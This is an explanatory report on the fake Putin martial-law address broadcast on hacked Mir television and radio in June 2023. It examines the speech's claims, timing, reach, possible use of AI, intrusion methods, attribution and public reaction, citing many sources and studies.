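# The Fake Putin Martial-Law Address on Hacked Russian Radio and Television, June 2023

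## What was broadcast on 5 June 2023, and what officials said

On Monday 5 June 2023, hackers replaced programmes on Mir, a public broadcaster based in Moscow, with radio and television versions of a fabricated speech by the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. A voice much like Putin's announced that Ukraine had invaded three Russian border regions, that martial law was in force there and that a general mobilisation would follow the same day. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, denied on 5 June that the speech was genuine.

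In a broadcast hijacking such as this one, someone breaks into a station's systems or signal and replaces its programme. Much of the press also called the speech a deepfake, meaning audio or video made or altered with machine learning so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. That label may be right, but Doak (2023), writing for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, cautioned that too little was known about how the video was made to be definite.

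### The situation in the border regions

Russia had been fighting its full-scale war in Ukraine for fifteen months. On 22 May 2023 two armed groups made up mostly of Russian citizens opposed to Putin, the Freedom of Russia Legion and the Russian Volunteer Corps, crossed from Ukraine into Russia's Belgorod region. They withdrew the next day, but on 1 June they began a second raid that was still going on when the fake address aired. Doak described the clashes as the most sustained on Russian territory since the invasion of 2022. Ukraine denied any part in them, according to *Kremlin Says Putin Mobilization Announcement Broadcast On Radio Stations Was 'Fake'*, a report by the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

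Belgorod's border towns were also being shelled. The region's governor, Vyacheslav Gladkov, said shells hit the market in Shebekino on 4 June, according to a press digest from Russia's Emergency Situations Ministry (2023). In the village of Murom, a shell hit a house whose owners had already moved to safety. Early on 5 June, Gladkov reported a fire at a power installation and suspected an explosive dropped from a drone, according to *Power installation on fire in Belgorod Region* (2023) from Russia's state news agency, TASS.

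Russians were meanwhile waiting for a Ukrainian counteroffensive. On 4 June Ukraine's defence ministry released a video of soldiers holding a finger to their lips, with a message that nobody would announce the start. VICE's *Russia Says ‘Fake’ Putin Address Declaring Martial Law Was a ‘Hack’* reported that Moscow said the next day it had beaten back a major attack in the Donetsk region, and that Kyiv called this a lie. Because Kyiv had said it would not announce the counteroffensive, a Russian listener would have expected any news of a big attack to come from Moscow.

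The two emergency measures in the speech also had recent precedents. On 21 September 2022 Putin had gone on air to order a partial mobilisation, which called up some reservists. He had so far resisted a general mobilisation, a call-up across the whole country, as Business Insider's *Russian TV airs apparent deepfake video of Putin ordering martial law* (2023) noted, and many Russians feared one.

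Under Russian law, the president may declare martial law in response to external aggression or the threat of it. Martial law permits curfews, the seizure of private property, restrictions on movement and the forced relocation of residents. On 19 October 2022 Putin decreed it for the four Ukrainian regions that Russia had annexed weeks earlier, effective the next day. This was its first use since the Second World War. A second decree set lower alert levels for the rest of the country. The highest of these, a "medium level of response", covered the regions bordering Ukraine, including Belgorod, Bryansk, Kursk, Voronezh and Rostov. For people living there, martial law would have been the next level up.

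### The speech, claim by claim

The text survives because listeners posted recordings on Telegram and other social networks. *Russian radio stations broadcast panicky announcement by Putin* (2023), from the Ukrainian news site Ukrainska Pravda, has one of the longer English versions. The address opens with a greeting to "Russian citizens, fellow citizens, brothers and sisters" and then turns immediately to the invasion.

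The voice said that Ukrainian troops, armed by NATO and acting with Washington's consent, had entered the Kursk, Belgorod and Bryansk regions at 4 a.m. that day, and that Russian border guards and soldiers were resisting a stronger enemy. Small armed groups were in fact fighting in Belgorod region, but they had raided two border districts, while the speech described an assault by the Ukrainian army across three regions.

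The speech then claimed that martial law was already in force in the same three regions by Putin's decree. The invasion it described would have provided the ground that Russian law requires for such a decree. No decree had been issued, and RFE/RL noted that the authorities had not introduced martial law there. Some outlets were imprecise about this part of the speech. The Moscow Times' *Radio Waves Air Fake Putin 'State of Emergency' Address* (2023) has a "state of emergency" where most other versions have martial law, though Russian law treats the two as separate regimes.

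The voice then asked residents of the three regions to evacuate deep into Russia. Free Russia Forum, a Russian opposition group, gives the fullest version of this passage in *Radio broadcast “Putin’s address” on mobilization in a number of regions* (2023), where the voice also asks residents to keep calm and obey the "local military administrations". Euromaidan Press' *Hackers air Putin deepfakes on Russian TV, radio ahead of Ukraine’s counteroffensive* adds the voice's claim that leaving home would save lives and let the army defend Russian land from "Ukrainian Nazis".

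The claim about evacuation was the closest to real events. DW's *Russian TV and radio stations hacked with fake Putin message* (2023) noted that some people had already left the areas nearest the border because of the shelling. Departures continued after the broadcast. A later digest from Russia's Emergency Situations Ministry (2023) quoted Gladkov on 10 June as saying that the authorities had moved more than 700 people from Shebekino district to other parts of Russia. These were local moves out of a shelled district, and nobody had ordered the evacuation of three whole regions.

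Finally, the voice said that Putin would sign a decree on general mobilisation that day, because the country had to unite all its forces. Several reports instead described the address as saying that a nationwide mobilisation had already begun, including the Reuters account carried by BreakingNews.ie, *Fake Putin address broadcast on Russian radio stations after hack*. On 6 June a reporter asked Peskov whether the authorities were discussing martial law or general mobilisation for certain regions. "I am unaware of that," he replied, according to TASS's *Kremlin unaware of possibility of declaring martial law in border regions*.

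The wording also echoed Soviet speeches about the German invasion of 1941. Bloomberg (2023), in *Hackers Faked Putin TV Speech of Attack on Russia, Kremlin Says*, identified three parallels. The fake address gave 4 a.m. as the hour of invasion and ended by promising that the enemy would be defeated and victory would be ours, as the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had done in his radio address of 22 June 1941. It also used the phrase "Brothers and sisters", as Stalin had when he addressed the population on 3 July 1941.

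English versions of the address differ slightly. The enemy is "dangerous and cunning" in one, "dangerous and perfidious" in another and "dangerous and subtle" in a third. These look like different translations of one Russian phrase and don't suggest that several speeches were in circulation.

### When it aired

The firmest times come from Mir's press service, which said that unidentified people had replaced the content of news programmes on Mir TV and Mir Radio from 12:41 p.m. to 1:18 p.m., according to TASS's *Hack into Mir TV, Mir Radio illegal, broadcasting restored*. The statement gives no time zone, but the times are probably Moscow time, since Mir has its headquarters there and the border regions keep the same time. The intrusion therefore took place in the early afternoon of a working day.

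Those 37 minutes are how long the intruders controlled Mir's programmes, not the length of the speech, whose published text would take only a minute or two to read aloud. VOA's *Russian Radio Hacked With Fake Putin Message* (2023) likewise reported that the hacking lasted around 40 minutes. Free Malaysia Today's *Russian radio stations hacked, played fake Putin message* (2023) said the broadcast "ran for 40 minutes", which suggests a speech of that length. Mir did not say whether the recording played once or many times, or what filled the rest of the period.

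Other reports put the event at the wrong time altogether:

- Free Russia Forum placed it in the morning of 5 June.
- Cyber Daily's *Hackers compromise Russian radio and TV stations to broadcast deepfake Putin address* (2023) had residents waking up to it, although the same article quotes Mir's times.
- Doak wrote of Monday night.
- VICE wrote of the weekend.

None of them gives evidence for the different time. Some writers may have placed the broadcast in the morning because the speech mentions 4 a.m., but that is the time it gives for the invented invasion.

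The order of events in TASS's report suggests that Peskov issued his denial before Mir made its statement. Mir had resumed normal programming by the time it did.

### Where people heard it

The speech claimed that Ukrainian troops had entered three border regions, which are easy to confuse with the three regions where the press reported that people heard it. Only Belgorod appears on both lists. The second list, of Rostov, Belgorod and Voronezh, comes from *Putin's 'martial law' address broadcast in 3 Russian regions* (2023), by the independent Russian outlet Meduza. Business Insider confused the two lists when it described Ukrainian troops entering three border regions and then wrote that stations "in these areas" had aired the message.

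| Region | Invaded, according to the speech | Address reportedly heard there | Response of regional officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgorod | Yes | Yes | Called it a deepfake |
| Kursk | Yes | No | – |
| Bryansk | Yes | In one account only | – |
| Voronezh | No | Yes | Relayed residents' reports of a hack |
| Rostov | No | Yes | Denied that any hack took place |

Only the *Russian War Report* by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, includes Bryansk among the regions where the address aired. It lists Voronezh, Bryansk and Belgorod, but not Rostov. It names no station or listener in Bryansk, which may have been included by mistake because the speech mentions the region.

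Many outlets repeated Meduza's list, which can make it look better supported than it is. The International Press Institute's alert, *Fake Putin speech broadcasted by radio in regions near Ukraine* (2023), credits Meduza for the list, as do Ukrainska Pravda, Euromaidan Press and VICE. Meduza's item credits the journalist Ksenia Sobchak and the Telegram channel 7x7 for the content of the speech, but it does not say which stations carried the speech in which region, or who heard it there.

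In a separate intrusion at about the same time, viewers of several cable channels in Russian-occupied Crimea saw a video from Ukraine's defence ministry about the coming counteroffensive. Cyber Daily quoted Oleg Kryuchkov, an adviser to the Russian-installed authorities, as saying that intruders had hacked a number of cable operators but that terrestrial television was working as usual. Crimea does not belong on either list because that video was not the fake address.

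### What officials confirmed and denied

"Definitely there was no address," Peskov told TASS, but he confirmed that there had been hacks in some regions. He said he knew of one at Radio Mir and in "some networks", as translated in The Independent (Muzaffar, 2023, *Deepfake Putin declares martial law and cries*). He said the authorities had regained control and were investigating. He did not name the regions, the other networks or any culprit.

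Mir's statement is narrower and more precise. It covers television as well as radio, gives the start and end of the intrusion, and calls everything aired in that time "an absolute fake and provocation". The two admissions are credible because neither the Kremlin nor a broadcaster gains from admitting that strangers took over a news programme. They establish that the speech was fake and that it aired on Mir, but not how many people received it or where.

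Belgorod officials called the message a deepfake and said it was meant to sow panic among residents, VOA reported. They offered no technical analysis to support that description.

The Voronezh regional government wrote on Telegram, "Some residents of the Voronezh Region are reporting more hacks into radio broadcasting frequencies," according to the English text in TASS's *Situation in Voronezh Region under control*. It added that there was no cause for concern. The word "more" refers to earlier incidents such as the one on 22 February 2023, when radio stations in at least nine Russian cities, including Voronezh, played air-raid sirens and a false missile warning, as described in Meduza's *Authorities blame hackers after air raid sirens sound over radio* (2023). BreakingNews.ie wrote that the government "confirmed" a hack in June, but the government had only passed on residents' reports. TASS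 traced the Voronezh story to Telegram accounts, which said that a woman had posted a video of the broadcast.

A social media post said that the address aired in Rostov region on 105.9 FM, the frequency of Ataman FM. The region's information ministry replied that reports of a hack at "the regional radio station" were untrue. Ataman FM's editor-in-chief, Roman Korneyev, told TASS that his station had never broadcast anything about such an address and was operating as usual.

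The claim that Ataman FM broadcast the address rests on an anonymous post, and Korneyev, the station's editor, denied it. He had an interest in protecting the station's name, and the regional authorities had reason to keep people calm because Rostov-on-Don houses the headquarters of Russia's Southern Military District. His denial is still more credible than the post, because he was in a position to know and nobody has rebutted him with a recording that can be tied to 105.9 FM.

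Korneyev and the ministry were both speaking only about the regional station, Ataman FM. Neither mentioned Mir, whose programmes the intruders had replaced. Someone in Rostov region who was listening to Mir Radio or watching Mir TV shortly before one o'clock could have received the fake address even if Ataman FM was never hacked, so Meduza's report and the Rostov denial could both be correct. Semafor stated as fact that the video aired in Rostov, but the published evidence does not establish that. Reports of the address in Belgorod and Voronezh are consistent with what officials there said that day, while its reach in Rostov remains in dispute.

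## What is known about how it was made, how it got on air and who did it

Neither Mir nor the Russian authorities have explained how the intruders got in, and nobody is publicly known to have claimed responsibility for the fake address. The main evidence available to outsiders is the recording.

### Whether the makers used AI

The radio version needed only a voice like Putin's, while the television version also needed a picture. A forger could have used machine learning for the voice, the picture, both or neither.

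A voice clone is synthetic speech in which a model imitates a particular person. Developers train the model on recordings of many speakers so that it learns how written text corresponds to sound. The forger then supplies samples of the target's voice. The model extracts features such as pitch, timbre and rhythm from the samples and uses them to generate speech from any text the forger types. Alternatively, an actor reads the text aloud, and the model changes the actor's voice into the target's while keeping the delivery.

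A few recordings are enough to clone a voice, according to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025). A year before the fake address, Amazon demonstrated a possible Alexa feature that could mimic a voice from less than a minute of audio, Fortune (2022) reported. A forger would have had many hours of Putin's recorded speeches to work from.

A lip-synced video usually starts from real footage. A model redraws the mouth and lower face in each frame to match a new soundtrack, then blends the result into the rest of the picture. In a face swap, an actor performs the speech and a model puts the target's face over the actor's. Some of these systems are generative adversarial networks, which pair a model that generates images with one that classifies images as real or generated. Training continues until the second model often misclassifies generated images as real.

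Older methods could also have produced the address. An impressionist could have read the speech, or an editor could have spliced it together from real recordings. Putin had spoken publicly about both mobilisation and martial law the previous autumn, which would have supplied some of the material, but whole sentences about an invasion of Kursk and Bryansk would have needed many splices. For television, a forger could have put a new soundtrack over old footage without altering the lip movements.

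Old footage of Putin has appeared in other fakes. *False claim*, by the Ukrainian media watchdog Detector Media, describes a video in which he seemed to announce a withdrawal from Ukraine and agree to pay reparations. The fact-checking project VoxCheck ran a reverse image search and found that the images came from a speech he had given at an anniversary ceremony.

The most detailed published analysis of the Mir footage is Doak's, from two days after the broadcast. Doak worked from imperfect copies and judged the fake reasonably well executed. Some details looked odd, such as wrinkles that seemed to disappear, but Doak did not think they were enough to call the video a deepfake.

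Popular checklists for spotting deepfakes include missing wrinkles. *«Ах, обмануть меня не трудно…»* (Shomova, 2025), a Russian study of political deepfakes, quotes one that also lists infrequent blinking and lips that do not match the voice. But video compression also removes fine detail, and social networks compress uploaded videos, so wrinkles missing from a Twitter copy may have been visible in the broadcast on Mir.

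Detection software might not settle how the address was made either. *Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of detection methods, found no detector that could withstand all current and future techniques for making fakes.

Crude fakes are easier to classify. In October 2026 a video circulated in which Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, seemed to call for martial law. Lenta.ru's *В Сети распространился фейк с призывом к объявлению военного положения в России* (2026) judged it AI-made mainly because the picture and sound were obviously poor. Doak found no flaws as obvious in the Mir video.

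Belgorod officials and many journalists called the address a "deepfake" before anyone had published an examination of it. DW used "fake message" in its headline and "deepfake" in the caption below. Semafor wrote that Peskov had confirmed that a deepfake video aired, but in the words it quoted, he mentioned only a hack.

Other outlets were more careful. The Moscow Times described the voice as "likely" artificial, and RFE/RL's *Air War* said AI had "probably" played a part. Bloomberg reported no indication of how the broadcast came to include what seemed to be Putin's voice and image.

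Some of the disagreement is about what "deepfake" means. Shomova notes that some scholars define a deepfake by the technology behind it, while others treat the term almost as a synonym for disinformation. A Belgorod official who called the address a deepfake may have meant only that it was a convincing forgery.

Peskov's comments on a later case show how easily people confuse the two meanings. In March 2024 he discussed a phone call that the singer Ekaterina Gurova had received from someone using Putin's voice. Once the Kremlin had made sure the caller was not Putin, he said, "it became clear that this was a deepfake", according to TASS's *Kremlin sounds alarm on deepfakes following fraudulent call using Putin's voice*. That does not follow, because the caller could have been a good impressionist.

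European politicians had made a similar mistake in 2022, after several mayors took video calls from a man they believed to be Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Early accounts blamed a deepfake, but Florian Gallwitz, a professor of computer science and media, and others later concluded that it was not a proper deepfake, Fortune reported.

No forensic study of the fake address appears to have followed Doak's article. With a clean copy of the broadcast, analysts could look for the original footage and check whether the area around the mouth differs from the rest of the face in sharpness or lighting. They could also check the soundtrack for joins, sudden changes in background noise and the traces that speech synthesis sometimes leaves.

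Analysts could also compare the speaker's mannerisms with Putin's. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (Boháček and Farid, 2022) describes a model of Zelensky's facial expressions and gestures, built from more than eight hours of authentic video from four settings, that could tell him from deepfake impostors. A similar model of Putin would be less useful here because it would test whether the speech was genuine, and everyone already agrees that it was not. To find out which tools the forger used, analysts would need the finer traces that compression tends to destroy.

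AI remains a likely explanation. It would account for both the voice and the picture, and Doak pointed out that the technology for convincing fakes of this kind had long been widely available. But nobody has ruled out an impressionist, and the published evidence does not show whether the makers used the same method for the voice and the face.

### How the intruders reached the air

Mir's statement, carried by TASS, did not describe the method. *Russian radio stations air Putin's 'emergency address' on Ukraine after hacker attack* (2023), from the Ukrainian news site Espreso, said that hackers had breached radio stations' websites. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because breaking into a website would not normally change what a transmitter sends out and would not explain the television version.

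A programme usually leaves the studio through a playout server, the computer that sends out scheduled material in order. A satellite or internet link then carries it to transmitters and cable operators, which deliver it to homes and cars. Intruders could replace it at any of these stages.

Two specialists who spoke anonymously to RFE/RL described in general terms how a broadcast can be hijacked. One, from the internet-monitoring organisation Roskomsvoboda, said that hackers would have to physically enter a station that had only the most basic equipment, but that most modern broadcasters are connected to the internet. A powerful enough transmitter can also take over a station's frequency from outside. The other specialist said that someone with remote access could change files or start a different audio programme.

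Each point of entry would affect a different audience, which gives some indication of how well it fits the events of 5 June.

| Point of entry | Who would receive the false programme | Fit with the Mir intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Studio or playout server | Potentially the channel's whole audience | Good, if Mir's television and radio shared systems |
| Satellite feed | Everyone whose transmitter or cable operator relied on that feed | Good, if the feed carried both services |
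| Transmitter site | People in one local area | Weak, since reports came from several regions |
| Radio frequency, overridden from outside | Listeners near the rogue transmitter | Weak, since it would leave television unchanged |

Mir gave the same start and end times for television and radio. That suggests the intruders broke in at a point that both services passed through, either inside the company or on a shared feed. This is only an inference, and it would not explain the other "networks" that Peskov said hackers had entered.

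The best-documented precedent is the series of false air-raid warnings in February 2023. The first, on 22 February, interrupted commercial radio in at least a dozen cities, from Belgorod to Tyumen in western Siberia, according to Radio World's *Hackers Disrupt Russian Radio*. The affected stations reportedly included Avtoradio, Comedy Radio, Humor FM and Relax FM, all owned by one company, GPM Radio.

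Russian accounts of that attack conflicted. The Emergency Situations Ministry blamed a hack of commercial radio stations' servers, while Avtoradio said the attackers had targeted the satellite signals that carried its programmes. Gazprom-Media, Russia's largest media company, also blamed an "attack on the infrastructure of a satellite operator", according to The Record's *Russia blames hackers as commercial radio stations broadcast fake air strike warnings* (2023).

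The broadcasters had an interest in blaming something outside their own systems, but the pattern fits their explanation. Belgorod and Tyumen are about 2,000 kilometres apart, and one attack on a shared feed seems more plausible than separate break-ins at stations in every city. A break-in at a central server could have had the same effect.

A second false alarm, on 28 February, reached radio stations and some television channels in places including Moscow, Voronezh and occupied Crimea. The ministry again blamed "server hacking". But two anonymous sources close to a large satellite television operator told the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti that the trouble came from Yamal-402, a Gazprom Space Systems satellite, according to Mind.ua's *Hackers who set off false air raid alarm spoofed Gazprom satellite signal*. One of them said that hackers had intercepted the satellite's signal. Experts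 corrected this, explaining that the attackers had replaced the signal, which is possible because a stronger transmission can drown out the genuine one. The sources' account is still more specific than the ministry's.

Other cases suggest that hackers got in through servers. On 12 June 2023, a week after the fake address, air-raid warnings again interrupted Russian radio. According to RFE/RL, the Telegram channel Mash reported that hackers had entered the central server of a network that distributes its programmes by satellite.

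In July 2022, hackers broke into Ukrainian stations owned by TAVR Media and aired a false report that Zelensky was in intensive care. TAVR said the attack was on its servers and networks, according to Detector Media's *Russian hackers infiltrated the airwaves of several Ukrainian radio stations*. The Record's *Ukrainian radio broadcaster hacked to spread fake news about Zelensky’s health* reported that the hackers tried to break into all nine of TAVR's stations, that its security team stopped most of the attempts, and that the company named only Melodia FM and Radio Bayraktar as interrupted.

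The Mir intrusion could therefore realistically have come through either a server or a satellite feed. Determining which would require Mir's technical records, or a reliable map of who saw the false programme and how they were receiving the channel.

### Who was responsible

The public evidence about who carried out the attack is circumstantial. IPI recorded it as coming from an unknown source. Doak described a consensus that either the Ukrainian state or a sympathetic third party was behind it, but added that nobody had proved this. Since then, no claim of responsibility, published investigation or prosecution has come to light.

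Much of the case that Ukraine or its sympathisers were responsible rests on timing. The address aired while Russians were expecting a counteroffensive, and on the day Moscow reported a major Ukrainian attack. In a Twitter post included in The Moscow Times' report, the journalist Matthew Luxmoore suggested that it might be part of a wider hacking operation, noting that televisions in Crimea had reportedly shown Ukrainian propaganda the day before.

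In Crimea, the Ukrainian defence ministry's video appeared on channels including Pyatnitsa and Rossiya, according to Euromaidan Press. Kryuchkov, the adviser to the Russian-installed authorities, did not say who was responsible. Ukraine's border guard service said several cable operators had cut their signal because of the hack.

Euromaidan Press said that both broadcasts appeared to support the counteroffensive, but that it was not known who was behind the Crimean one. The ministry had already publicly released its video, so anyone with access to the cable systems could have shown it. The intrusions also had different targets, local cable operators in Crimea and a national broadcaster based in Moscow. No published technical evidence connects the two.

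The likely motive does little to identify who did it. Kyle Walter, head of research at Logically, told Doak that this kind of attack is probably meant to undermine "psychological stability" among Russians. The Ukrainian government, independent hackers or Russians fighting against Putin could all have wanted that.

Hijackers also broadcast messages in the name of Russian armed groups that month. On 12 June a message from the Freedom of Russia Legion asked people in Crimea to report Russian troop movements to the Ukrainian military. Earlier in June a message from the Russian Volunteer Corps, heard in Sochi and elsewhere, threatened an attack on Crimea. RFE/RL attributed both hacks to the groups. Both messages named their supposed senders. The makers of the fake address could not name themselves in it without revealing that it was fake, though they could have claimed it later.

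The pro-Ukrainian group Sudo rm-RF claimed responsibility for an October 2024 attack that took down the online streams of two Russian state channels, Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) reported. A Ukrainian military intelligence source described a later television hijacking to The Kyiv Independent for *'Cyber partisans' hack Russian TV, broadcast battlefield casualties and 'truth' about war* (2025). No one is known to have claimed responsibility for the fake address, but this is not strong evidence against either kind of attacker, since a group may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it entered a network.

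Russian officials had been quicker to accuse Ukraine in February. The governments of Belgorod and Voronezh presumed that the attack of 22 February came "from the Ukrainian side", but The Record reported that the culprit was unknown. According to Mind.ua, one of Vedomosti's two sources on the 28 February alarm placed the antenna in Ukraine, while the other said that someone could interrupt the signal from anywhere in the satellite's coverage area.

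A firmer attribution of the Mir intrusion would need evidence that independent specialists could check, such as access records or signal measurements. A claim of responsibility containing details only the intruders could know would also help. The Russian authorities are not known to have published any findings from the investigation Peskov mentioned.

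## Whether people believed it and whether there was panic

Regional officials said the hackers wanted to sow panic, but that is not evidence of how listeners reacted. *Deepfake Putin Warns Civilians to Prepare for 'Martial Law'* (2023), an article on the celebrity news site RadarOnline, nevertheless stated as fact that the fake address had "sparked hysteria". According to its headline, the Kremlin blamed hackers for the hysteria, but Peskov's published comments did not mention any hysteria.

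People could also have believed the speech without panicking. Someone might have thought it was real for ten minutes and done no more than phone a relative.

### Signs of a reaction

Doak thought a significant number of Russians had probably heard the message, but saw no sign that it had caused chaos or mass hysteria. Kyle Walter of Logically told Doak that, judging by the bigger Russian Telegram channels, there had been no mass confusion or panic. Walter thought claims of panic in the border regions were hard to confirm but possible, since people there had lived with shelling and attacks for weeks.

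DFRLab, which also monitors Russian channels, did not mention panic in its weekly report on 8 June. The only domestic consequence it mentioned was that members of the Russian parliament had set out to draft a law requiring labels on content made by neural networks. Its item on the address was only three paragraphs long, so the omission is weak evidence that there was no panic.

Owners of large Telegram channels choose what to post, and many of their readers live far from the border. A frightened family in Belgorod would be more likely to phone relatives or write in a neighbourhood chat, which outside analysts rarely see. Some people watching television or listening to the radio that Monday lunchtime may not have used Telegram. Walter noted that Russians can face penalties for sharing opinions critical of the military, which may have discouraged others from posting about the broadcast.

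Telegram posts can also make the public seem more afraid than it is. After Ukraine's army entered Kursk region in August 2024, Russian channels claimed that Ukraine intended to attack nuclear power plants, according to DFRLab's *Russian milbloggers employed nuclear scare tactics following Ukrainian incursion of Kursk* (2024). A count of alarming posts would have reflected the channels' scare tactics as much as their readers' fear.

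Other news soon displaced the story. DFRLab found that pro-Russian channels began reporting on the collapse of the Nova Kakhovka dam, in occupied southern Ukraine, at about 3 a.m. on 6 June, some fourteen hours after the hijacking.

Records of emergency calls, road traffic or shop sales in Belgorod that afternoon would be better evidence than Telegram, but Doak and Walter cited none. The closest thing to a local account is from Voronezh, where the regional government said residents were reporting "more hacks". If officials passed on those reports accurately, some listeners had recognised the broadcast as a hijacking.

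False air-raid alarms in February had given people reason to be suspicious. The alarm on 28 February also sounded in the city of Belgorod, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Air-raid warning issued on TV and radio in Russia and Crimea* (2023).

People near the border were already frightened, so any extra fear the fake address caused is hard to detect. DW's *Attacks in Russia 'destroy myth of Putin's invincible army'* (2023), published three days before the broadcast, described panic among residents fleeing a shelled border town. "We are terrified," said one woman who had left all her belongings behind.

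Global Voices' *The war has spread to the territory of Russia* (2023) reports that by 1 June, Shebekino had been under fire daily for more than a week, and local authorities had urged residents to leave "if needed" but had not ordered an evacuation. An instruction from Putin to evacuate would therefore have sounded plausible there. But even if the roads were crowded on 5 June, that would not show that people believed the speech, because many already had a good reason to leave.

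The choice of channel probably made the speech more convincing. Walter said people in many places still assume official television and radio carry verified information, and that this trust is even higher in Russia, where the state regulates both heavily. Doak thought viewers were unlikely to notice small flaws in the picture on a channel they trusted. Rostov's information ministry denied any hack there and advised people to rely only on official sources, TASS reported, but that advice would have been little help to people who had just heard the speech on Mir.

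It is unknown how many people heard the address. Euromaidan Press wrote that Mir ranked sixth among Russian channels for news consumption, but a ranking does not give the size of the audience, especially for 37 minutes of a working day. Anyone who believed the speech probably did not believe it for long, because the denial came quickly.

### What such a broadcast might achieve

Phillip Ingram, a former senior military intelligence officer, expected the main effect to come later. He told Doak that Russians get almost all their information from state-controlled outlets, and that people who had believed the speech might start to wonder what else on those outlets was false. For that reason, he called the operation "quite a good success".

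Ingram's argument requires listeners to believe the speech, learn that it was fake and then blame the broadcaster. But the authorities said from the start that hackers were responsible, which gave listeners someone else to blame. A viewer could conclude that Mir had poor security and still trust its news.

Bogdan Litvin, national coordinator of the Russian anti-war movement Vesna, told RFE/RL that sirens and warnings of rocket attacks would probably make people more afraid without turning them against the war. Litvin said this might lead to "a short-term consolidation around the authorities" and support for repression. Litvin did not object to hijacking broadcasts, but thought it would be more productive to persuade Russians that they were losing their money, their future and the lives of their relatives to the war.

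The fake address could have had opposite effects. Its story of a Ukrainian invasion resembled the frightening messages that Litvin criticised, but its threat of general mobilisation reminded families what they might lose in the war. An anonymous member of the Anti-War Committee of Kuban, an underground group in southern Russia, told RFE/RL that hacks were useful because they "let people understand there is a war going on".

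These predictions come from people with relevant experience, but none of them cited a survey of listeners. The predictions would have been hard to test with a poll, because less than three weeks later a much larger crisis gave Russians new reasons both to doubt the authorities and to rally behind them.

### Two real emergencies

On 23 June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, founder of the Wagner mercenary group, began a mutiny against Russia's military leadership. Wagner forces occupied the headquarters of the Southern Military District in Rostov-on-Don and advanced towards Moscow. The next morning Putin gave a genuine emergency address. He described the mutiny as treason and promised harsh action, according to DFRLab's *Russian War Report Special Edition*.

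The authorities announced a counter-terrorist operation in Moscow and the surrounding region, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Wagner withdraws from Moscow, Prigozhin leaves for Belarus after striking deal* (2023). Michigan Public's *Putin accuses Wagner Group of a treasonous 'military uprising' in Russia* (2023) reported a similar operation in Rostov-on-Don. Russia's internet regulator warned that the government could restrict internet access in areas covered by a counter-terrorist operation. Putin did not declare martial law or mobilisation, even while mutineers controlled a military headquarters.

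The invasion described in the fake address partly came true on 6 August 2024, when Ukraine's army entered Kursk region. Russian authorities evacuated border districts and declared a counter-terrorist operation in Kursk, Belgorod and Bryansk, the three regions the address had named. They did not impose martial law there or order a general mobilisation.

In both emergencies the state used a milder measure than those in the fake address, which makes the speech look exaggerated in hindsight. But both happened after 5 June 2023, and the most recent examples listeners had that day were Putin's decrees of autumn 2022, which had gone further than the state's response to either emergency.

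People who changed channels on 5 June and found ordinary programmes would have had a reason to doubt the speech, but they could not be sure it was fake, because state television could also be slow to react to a real crisis. DFRLab noted that during the Wagner mutiny later that month, a presenter on the state news channel Rossiya 24 seemed to have no instructions and told viewers that a commercial would follow the commercial.

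During the Wagner mutiny, crowds in Rostov came out to watch the soldiers, and some people thanked them. Later, civilians ran from the area when they heard an explosion. DFRLab could follow these scenes within hours because people filmed them and the videos spread on Telegram. If crowds had fled Belgorod on 5 June, there would probably also be some footage of it, but there would be none of people who were afraid in their homes.

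### Tests of cloned voices

Experiments give some idea of how often people mistake a cloned voice for a real one, but they apply to the fake address only if its makers cloned Putin's voice, which is likely but unproven.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested 604 listeners on clones of 220 American speakers, made with a commercial service from ElevenLabs. In one of two groups, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without being told that some voices might be artificial. They judged a real voice and its clone to be the same person about 80% of the time, but rarely made that mistake with two different people who sounded alike.

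The other 300 listeners knew that some clips were artificial and had to pick them out. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Listeners therefore mistook clones for a particular person's voice more often than they mistook them for human speech, though both mistakes were common.

Putin's voice could have been easier or harder to judge than the voices in the study. The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners did better with longer ones, so a speech of a minute or two might have been easier to judge. But they did worse with scripted speech, and a presidential address is scripted. Barrington and colleagues pointed out that political speeches are unusual because most listeners already know the speaker's voice and cadences. In an earlier experiment they describe, people told fabricated political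 speeches from real ones at least 80% of the time with both video and audio, but did worse with audio alone.

Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online game. In each round, players judged whether a clip was real or fake, with an even chance of either. The fakes came from 138 speech-generation systems. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021, but accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

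Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real recordings. That is plausible, but the genuine clips differed between the two years, so some of the change may come from the choice of recordings. The players were also volunteers, and all the speech was in English. Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI, which sells speech synthesis.

These percentages do not apply to Belgorod. Players of a game know that fakes are coming, and many expect to hear one every other round. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that prior information about possible fakes affects how well people recognise them. People do worse without a warning. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) puts the accuracy of inattentive listeners close to chance. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most experiments also use short clips without context. People who heard the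 fake address had plenty of context, including shelling nearby, rumours of a counteroffensive and the name of a familiar station.

An older experiment came closer to that situation. In *Hello, It's Me* (2021), researchers used a synthetic voice for one of the interviewers and told participants that it sounded poor because the interviewer was sick. One participant thought the voice "pretty weird" but went along with it because they trusted the interviewers. The researchers concluded that the trusted setting probably mattered more than whether participants knew the speaker's voice. In four interviews without the excuse, participants were more sceptical afterwards. Mir may have provided a similarly trusted setting, though continuing an interview is a much smaller step than leaving home because of an invasion.

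### Doubts about genuine recordings

A fake can also do harm after it is exposed by making people doubt genuine recordings. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called one consequence the "liar's dividend". A politician caught on a real recording can escape blame by calling it a deepfake, and the excuse becomes more believable as more people learn that convincing fakes exist.

The incident could help a Russian official disown a real recording later, since hackers had shown that they could put a fake Putin on national television. Peskov's denial on 5 June was not such a case, because the speech was fake.

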